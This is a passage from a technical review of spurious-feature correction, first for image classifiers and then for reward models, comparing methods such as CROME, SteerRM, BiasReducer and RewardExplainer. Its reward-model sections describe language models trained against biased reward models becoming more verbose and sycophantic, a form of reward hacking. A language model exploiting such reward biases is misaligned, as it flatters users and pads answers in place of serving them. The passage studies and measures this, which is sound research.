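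Li and colleagues then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with methods aimed at other features. Editing textures or backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and six points is three images. The evidence is clearer for EIIL, after which the watermark lowered overall accuracy by 33.5 points, compared with 25.4 after standard last-layer training.

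### Seven features and very long lists

Two years earlier, *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) compared methods that need a list of spurious features with methods that don't, using data with many such features. Its Biased MNIST dataset puts a handwritten digit in one cell of a 3 × 3 grid. Seven other properties, such as the digit's colour, its position and the shapes in the other cells, each have ten possible values. Each property takes the value associated with the digit 70% of the time in training and 10% of the time, the chance rate, in the test set.

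They also used CelebA and GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs in which some answers are much rarer than others. On each dataset, all the methods used the same network and the same tuning procedure. The scores below are accuracies averaged over groups, so they are not comparable with worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Uses a list | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
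| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

Learning from Failure trains one network to rely on features that are easy to learn, and trains a second with more weight on examples that are hard for the first. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs, without detecting any spurious features, so that one dominant feature doesn't prevent the network from learning others.

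For Biased MNIST, the table averages results over seven lists that each name one feature. The list-based methods reduced reliance on the named feature but generally not on the others. They did worse than standard training even when the list named all seven. Seven features with ten values each have ten million possible combinations, so almost every group is empty and the methods have little to balance.

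The scores in the GQA-OOD column are also averages over different lists, and the poor averages come from very long lists. With only two groups, common and rare answers, group DRO scored 46.9% and invariant risk minimisation 47.2%, about the same as the best method without a list. With 133,328 groups, they scored 19.4% and 33.8%.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that research should focus on methods that don't need a list of spurious features. Their results only partly support this. Learning from Failure was the only method that beat standard training on Biased MNIST, but it had the lowest score on CelebA. Spectral decoupling was slightly worse than standard training on Biased MNIST, and its lead on GQA-OOD comes from a single run.

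Their experiments also show that a network's architecture affects which features it uses. The original network hardly used the digit's position: its accuracy differed by 2.2 to 8.7 points between usual and unusual positions. After they added layers that encode coordinates, the gaps grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

### Features that take longer to learn

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), Joshi, Xue and colleagues varied how quickly networks learn the spurious feature. Their SpuCoSun dataset has four classes of scene, including recreational and residential, and an image generator added an object to each scene. In the fast version, the object associated with recreational scenes is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, which makes the feature harder to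 learn. In both versions, 98.5% of the scenes in each class contain the kind of object associated with that class.

A second dataset, SpuCoAnimals, has four classes of birds and dogs with eight combinations of class and background. For every method, the researchers tried 16 random combinations of settings and used group labels on a validation set to choose among them. Worst-group accuracies were:

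| Method | Other use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun, fast | SpuCoSun, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 80.1 | 78.7 | 56.8 | 39.0 | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| Just Train Twice | None | 83.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 | 57.4 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | None | 91.6 | 86.5 | 80.5 | 61.6 | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | None | 83.5 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 65.9 |
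| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set | 85.1 | 89.4 | 78.7 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set | 90.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 68.2 | 67.3 |
| Group balancing | Training set | 88.1 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 69.9 | 64.4 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | Training set | 85.7 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| Progressive data expansion | Training set | 90.3 | 91.0 | 84.3 | 70.1 | 66.0 | 67.6 |

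Progressive data expansion starts with a small balanced set and gradually adds the remaining data. SPARE ranks first on Waterbirds, but a list-based method ranks first in every other column. Testing only on Waterbirds would therefore make automatic detection look unusually good.

SPARE was within two points of the best method on the fast version of SpuCoSun but almost eight points behind on the slow version, where the spurious feature takes longer to learn. Just Train Twice also did worse on the slow version. The early model also uses some of the core feature in that version, so both methods put more minority examples in the majority group. EIIL, however, did slightly better on the slow version.

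Networks learned even the slow feature before the core feature, so this test is fairly mild and leaves out features that a network learns last.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also grew with the number of groups. The largest gap for any method was about 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 points with eight groups and 18 points with 16 groups. Part of this increase may come from measurement noise. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points at 70% accuracy. Even if all 16 groups were equally difficult, the lowest measured score would be about 5 points below the average.

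### Larger pretrained models

Most of these rankings come from ResNet-50 or smaller networks. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. They gave the models no training on the benchmarks and classified each image by its similarity to text such as "a photo of a truck car". Rank correlations with the models' scores were:

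| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were not reliably better when there were two spurious features. Among models that differed only in size, the larger one had higher accuracy on UrbanCars in 12 comparisons and lower accuracy in 13. Carefully selecting the training data seemed to matter more. The best model had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% on UrbanCars and 89.2% on CelebA, close to those of the best corrected ResNet-50 models in Joshi, Xue and colleagues' tests. But Sarridis and colleagues' models were never trained on the skewed data, so these scores don't show how much they would learn its correlations if trained further on it.

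When a model trains on skewed data, its earlier training can matter as much as the correction method. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that standard training of one vision transformer on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% after pretraining on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and 69.9% after pretraining on 21,000. With the paper's correction method, the two versions scored 86.4% and 86.8%. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), finetuning DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, beat all the earlier robustness methods on tests with changed backgrounds, but finetuning the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet did not. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text, with much higher worst-group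 accuracy on MultiNLI for DeBERTa-v3 than for the older BERT.

It is less certain whether the older rankings of correction methods still hold. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) compares its vision-transformer method with 15 others, five of which use group labels. It takes the other methods' results from their original papers whenever possible, so differences between networks can affect the ranking.

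Alavi's November 2026 comparison uses the same network for all methods, but it is again ResNet-50. On UrbanCars, ShortcutProbe reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% without group labels, ahead of deep feature reweighting (86.9%) and group DRO (80.5%). Methods that use group labels usually do better, but ShortcutProbe learns from validation images, and UrbanCars has a balanced validation set. On Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog images with misleading locations, ShortcutProbe did no better than standard training on either of the two versions tested. Alavi also found the predicted trade-off between features in a CLIP vision transformer, a newer type of network.

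### What a fair comparison has to fix

Three studies tested the same methods on UrbanCars with ResNet-50, and their results differ a great deal. The first column below is accuracy on images where both features are unusual, calculated from Li and colleagues' figures. The others are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Li and colleagues | Joshi, Xue and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.4 | 56.8 | 20.0 |
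| Just Train Twice | 55.8 | 68.3 | 71.2 |
| Group DRO | 75.2 | 78.9 | 80.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 44.5 | 81.9 | 86.9 |

Deep feature reweighting ranks third in one study and first in the other two. Joshi, Xue and colleagues improved on Li and colleagues' results by 23 points on average, which they attribute to more careful tuning. They also used group labels to tune standard training, whereas Alavi used the model from the last epoch. This may explain much of the 37-point difference in the first row.

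A fair comparison therefore has to give every method the same pretrained network, the same number of tuning attempts and the same labels for choosing among them. Shared software can help. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) puts 12 methods and seven datasets into one framework because inconsistent implementations and evaluations were making progress difficult. To show how a method would cope with an incomplete list, the comparison also has to keep either the background or the object unlabelled until the final test, including in the validation data.

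Detection should be scored separately, because accuracy after retraining combines errors from detection and correction. Alavi's method uses language models to suggest spurious features from a network's mistakes, then trains on images in which those features have been changed. It identified both spurious features in UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy was 94.1% when the benchmark's own tools changed the features, but 72.0% when an image generator did. Across the datasets Alavi checked, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Someone who saw only the final accuracy would mistake the lower score for poor detection.

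Joshi, Xue and colleagues measured detection directly, by checking how often a method correctly assigned validation examples to the majority or minority. This score was positively correlated with worst-group accuracy after retraining. Tuning with this score also takes about 100 times less computation, because it doesn't require retraining a model for every setting.

With several spurious features, a single score like this may not show which ones a method found, so each feature needs a separate score. These scores still cover only labelled features, so a detector that found the black bars in Delzer and Bender's tissue images would get no credit for them. Evaluators can plant features and keep them secret from the people running the detector, as long as they also check by hand whether unexpected findings are real.

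## Finding biases in reward models

An evaluator can sort a classifier's examples into groups by class and attribute, but a reward model offers no such fixed set of groups. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, which developers use to train a language model. Its own training data usually consists of pairs of answers, with a record of which one people chose. The reward model r learns to minimise

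−log σ( r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer) )

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher.

This loss doesn't depend on why people chose an answer. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, better formatted or more flattering, the model can lower its loss by rewarding those properties. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same preferences, no matter how many comparisons people make. The list of possible spurious features is also open-ended. It might include emoji, apologies or a confident tone, and many of these properties are useful in some answers.

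Some benchmarks include a set of examples that resembles a minority group. In the Hard part of RM-Bench, the correct answer is plain and the wrong one has better formatting, while in the Easy part the correct answer usually has better formatting. One reward model tested in *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) preferred the correct answer in 91.9% of Easy pairs but only 33.9% of Hard pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

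### How training amplifies a preference

Developers usually train the language model to raise its average score while staying close to the original model. A setting β determines how strongly it must stay close. The best solution to this problem is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, and the reward model gives them 0.2 extra points although they are no better than the rest. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e² = 7.4, so 45% of answers become flattering. With β = 0.05, the share is 86%. Best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, also favours whatever earns extra points.

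Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) observed this in *BIASREDUCER* when they trained two small language models against an existing reward model. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, and its score for unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74, but its quality rating hardly changed (4.24 to 4.29 out of 10). Llama-3.2-3B's sycophancy score rose from 0.06 to 0.11. Another language model assigned all these scores and ratings.

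### Corrections for length

When developers already suspect length, they can balance the lengths in the preference data, or build a reward model that scores length separately from quality. They can also subtract a penalty:

corrected score = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A more careful version estimates how much the score depends on length and subtracts only that amount. Huang and colleagues' 2025 calibration method does this with a smooth curve instead of a straight line.

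Each of these corrections targets one named feature, so it may make the model do worse when an unlisted feature is misleading, as happened in UrbanCars.

### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues study how correcting for one feature affects the others. They start with a list of measurable features and a fixed set of answers for evaluation, which they call the audit distribution. The true reward is how good an answer really is, and a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known.

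Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on which other features are on the list. If longer answers are better only because they contain more correct facts, length is spurious when the list includes the number of correct facts and relevant when it does not. Preference data alone cannot fully determine whether a feature is spurious, because nobody observes the true reward directly.

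After a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare the newly trained language model with one trained on the uncorrected scores:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Some other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A small example shows how substitution can happen. Suppose length and confidence, measured in standard deviations, are normally distributed in the original model's answers. Their correlation is −0.5, because hedging makes answers longer. The reward model gives one point per standard deviation of each, and β is 1. Training then raises average length by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and average confidence by the same amount. If someone removes the reward for length, training instead lowers average length by 0.5 and raises average confidence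 by 1, twice as much as before, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

With a correlation of +0.5, the same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1. The result therefore depends on both the reward model and the language model that developers train. Lamparth and colleagues build their main theorem on this by constructing four original language models for which the reward model, the correction and the audit data are identical, but the outcomes are success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. No score computed from the audit data can distinguish these cases, even if it includes the true reward. Measuring the true reward and every listed feature on the trained models' own answers is enough to distinguish them. The classification is strict, because any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease, counts against a correction.

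To test this in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with three sizes of length penalty and four random seeds for each:

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

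Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. But the experiment doesn't establish that the reward model had to reward confidence for this to happen. Hedges add tokens, so a length penalty discourages them directly. In the example above, removing the reward for length would raise confidence by the same 0.5 even if the reward model didn't reward confidence.

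Penalising length could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

They also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. Huang and colleagues' calibration cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, while best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after calibration, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, a set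 of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after calibration, and accuracy dropped by 3.6 points in one case. The other correction, which some of the same researchers had published earlier, improved results for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works, and none reports enough to confirm a clean success. Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting, some of them only in the re-test. Twelve report an improvement after optimisation but don't track the other features, and 13 don't measure the true reward after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction on at least two different language models and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy, though this can rule out substitution only among the features that someone measures.

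### Starting from the qualities that should matter

CROME reverses the usual list. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, argue that the qualities that make an answer good are few and stable, while the spurious features are numerous and mostly unknown. Their method therefore needs only the first kind:

1. A language model names the qualities that matter for the task, such as factuality and relevance.
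2. It rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities, and the better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The method also takes pairs of answers and attaches an unrelated question to them. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the label is a tie.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

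For a tie, the loss is −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. A reward model that gives points for length will score the two irrelevant answers differently, which raises its loss. But it might learn to ignore length only when an answer is irrelevant, which would not help with ordinary questions.

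CROME's theory assumes that changing a relevant quality doesn't change any spurious feature. Real rewrites often break this assumption, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The ties are partly meant to compensate for this, because they include the rewritten pairs. Under the theory's assumptions, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so having many unknown ones adds little error.

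The results below are for a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data.

| RewardBench accuracy | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

With other base models and training set-ups, CROME's average lead over RRM ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points, though it often did slightly worse on difficult chat. It was more accurate than the other two under 21 of 23 changes that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. However, these changes reduced CROME's accuracy by 19.8%, nearly as much as RRM's 21.5%, so much of its advantage seems to come from judging answers better in general, and less from resisting irrelevant changes.

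When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick in 44.8% of cases and the standard reward model's pick in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. GPT-4 may have stylistic biases of its own.

### Editing features inside the reward model

SteerRM looks inside an existing reward model for a bias named in advance, Markdown formatting. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity by combining a few features from a large set. Researchers had already trained these on the underlying language model, so SteerRM needs no training of its own.

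To choose the features, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and strip the formatting from a copy of each. For every feature, they measured how much more active it was on the formatted version and computed

score = average difference / (variance of the difference + a small constant)

after rescaling the average and the variance to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds to formatting only in computer code would have a high variance and so a low score. They kept the ten highest-scoring features in the first ten layers. One of the high-ranking features responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these ten features to zero and reconstructs the layer's activity from the rest.

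Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on Hard pairs but fell by 5.1 on Easy pairs and by 1.0 on pairs with the same formatting. Some loss on Easy pairs is expected, because formatting no longer helps the models pick the right answer. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so about 70% of it remained. Other differences in style may explain part of the remaining gap.

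Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from each layer, without an autoencoder. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. This method is cruder than ClArC's projection because it shifts plain answers as far as formatted ones. Reusing features from one reward model in another was also risky. In the model with 33.9% accuracy on Hard pairs, using borrowed features raised Hard accuracy to 62.3% but cut Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%, possibly because it removed signals that the model used to judge whether an answer was clearly organised.

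BiasReducer begins with a longer list: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. It changes only the reward model's last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. A network similar to a sparse autoencoder learns one coordinate for each attribute from measured differences between answers and from deliberate rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions. The method then finds the direction C in which the internal features vary with that coordinate and changes the last layer's weights w to

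w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

With λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. For each attribute, BiasReducer picks the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a set amount.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the original scores vary with them and, separately, by how much each edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and combines the edits for the top few attributes. This requires answers and scores but no record of which answers people preferred. With 100 examples, it made the same selection as with the full dataset in 89% of trials.

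| Average accuracy over five reward models | Original | RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict, where style conflicts with people's choices, raises the average only to chance. A reward model that had started to penalize good formatting would also improve on such pairs. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against this.

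The training experiments are more convincing. When trained with the edited reward model, Qwen3-4B wrote answers that averaged 285 words instead of 331, its sycophancy fell from 0.08 to 0.04, and its quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53. Llama-3.2-3B also became less verbose and less sycophantic, and its quality stayed the same. This is close to the test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend, although they would also want stated confidence to be measured.

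### Proposing mechanisms and testing them

RewardExplainer doesn't need a list of attributes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to describe, in words, what a reward model responds to:

1. The explainer reads two answers that the reward model scored differently and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference.
2. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
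3. The reward model scores both rewrites. A proposal succeeds if the first score rises and the second falls.
4. The explainer trains on the successes and failures, so that it makes better proposals for new pairs.

For one reward model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an earlier method with predefined attributes. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, 25% would pass. Adding a behaviour tends to lengthen an answer and removing it tends to shorten it, so unrelated proposals could pass if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. The rewriting model is instructed to keep the length as similar as possible, which should reduce this problem.

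The method used 50 pairs of answers to identify six suspicious mechanisms in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B: padding, prestigious-sounding language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. These are more specific than "length" or "confidence". The example of assertive wording changes only "can" to "should" in a sentence about expected accuracy.

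He and colleagues then added such mechanisms to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answer. For comparison, they trained copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data:

| RewardHackBench accuracy | Original | Ordinary data | Data with added mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
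| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced about 60% to 70% of each gain. The mechanisms contributed more on JudgeBiasBench, where RM-Mistral-7B improved from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% with ordinary data alone. The model's accuracy on a general test fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%.

### When the relevant factors are recoverable

None of these methods is guaranteed to separate spurious features from relevant ones. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, by Ng and colleagues, proves that the two can be separated under certain conditions. They assume that hidden factors, some of them spurious, generate each prompt and answer. They aim to recover the non-spurious factors as a set, possibly in a different coordinate system.

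The first theorem requires a stand-in for the spurious factors, such as a record of each answer's length. It also assumes that the text determines the hidden factors exactly, and that the probability of any event that depends on the spurious factors differs between at least two values of the stand-in. A stand-in with only two values, such as "short" and "long", can be enough.

The theorem defines the non-spurious factors as everything statistically independent of the stand-in. If correct answers tend to be longer, correctness is not independent of length, so the method would count correctness as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues' definition would not, because correctness still affects the true reward when length is known.

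Without a stand-in, the second theorem uses differences between the people who label the data. Each person's preferences must be a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, and four conditions must hold:

- Everyone's preferences depend on all the non-spurious factors.
- No spurious factor influences everyone.
- The weights vary in enough independent ways.
- The hidden factors themselves vary in enough independent ways.

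The non-spurious factors are then the ones that everyone responds to. If one person responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, the method keeps 3 and 4. But if everyone likes flattery, the method treats flattery as non-spurious too. This approach doesn't contradict the ZIN theorem, because knowing who gave each label is extra information, much like environment labels.

Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a stand-in, on small language models. In one dataset, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers in training, then varied how often this held in the test data. Their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for a standard reward model and 54% for an earlier correction. In a second dataset, where shoe colour and size were correlated with the sentiment of reviews, the figures were 60%, 31% and 34%. The method is more robust than the other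 two, but its worst accuracy is only 10 to 13 points above guessing.

### Spurious features in the preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK, which propose rules and test them statistically, on the six parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for evaluating reward models. The strongest or most informative rules were:

| Part | Property of the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
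|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a request for personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

In the Focus part, length and formatting were also the main signs of a rejected answer. In Precise_IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed. Precise_IF may contain no superficial cues, or only cues that a line of code can't express.

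Ravuru and Srivastava present these results as recovering known reward-model biases, but they did not test a reward model. The results also often point in the opposite direction to the usual bias towards long answers. In Ties, 84% of the answers much longer than their prompt were rejected, which implies that about 72% of the other answers were. A reward model that simply penalised length would gain some accuracy there, so the rules are more useful as warnings about the benchmark than as evidence of reward-model bias.

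### Who decides what is spurious

The odds ratio of 161 may not reflect a spurious feature at all. If someone asks for another person's private details, refusing is probably the right answer. Statistics cannot distinguish this case from the opening phrase in the mathematics answers, so each method gets the judgement from somewhere else:

| Method | What it must know in advance | What settles whether a feature is spurious |
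|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | The feature and how to measure it | The developer's choice |
| CROME | Nothing about spurious features | A language model's list of relevant qualities |
| SteerRM | The feature and matched pairs of answers | The developer's choice |
| BiasReducer | A list of attributes | The list; influence on scores decides which edits to apply |
| RewardExplainer | No attributes | A language model's filtering of the mechanisms |
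| Ng and colleagues, with a stand-in | A record of the spurious feature | Statistical dependence on that record |
| Ng and colleagues, without one | Who gave each label | Disagreement between labellers |

These judgements can be debatable, as the filtering step in RewardExplainer shows. GPT-5.5 helped decide which mechanisms had little to do with quality, and these included stating uncertainty precisely. In He and colleagues' example, the rewritten answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the prompt. Penalising invented figures is reasonable, but a reward model trained on such examples might also learn to penalise well-founded ones. Repeating the user's context is similarly debatable, since it can be padding or can let the user check that the model has understood the question.

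Relying on agreement between labellers has different drawbacks. If only blind users object to answers that depend on a table their software reads badly, Ng and colleagues' second method would discard that objection because not everyone shares it. It would also keep a preference for confident answers if all the labellers had it.

Developers could put some of these questions to users by showing them two answers that differ in a single behaviour, like the pairs that RewardExplainer creates. This would work fairly well for headings or length, where users can judge what helps them, but less well for flattery, because someone may sincerely prefer an answer that agrees with them and be worse off for it.
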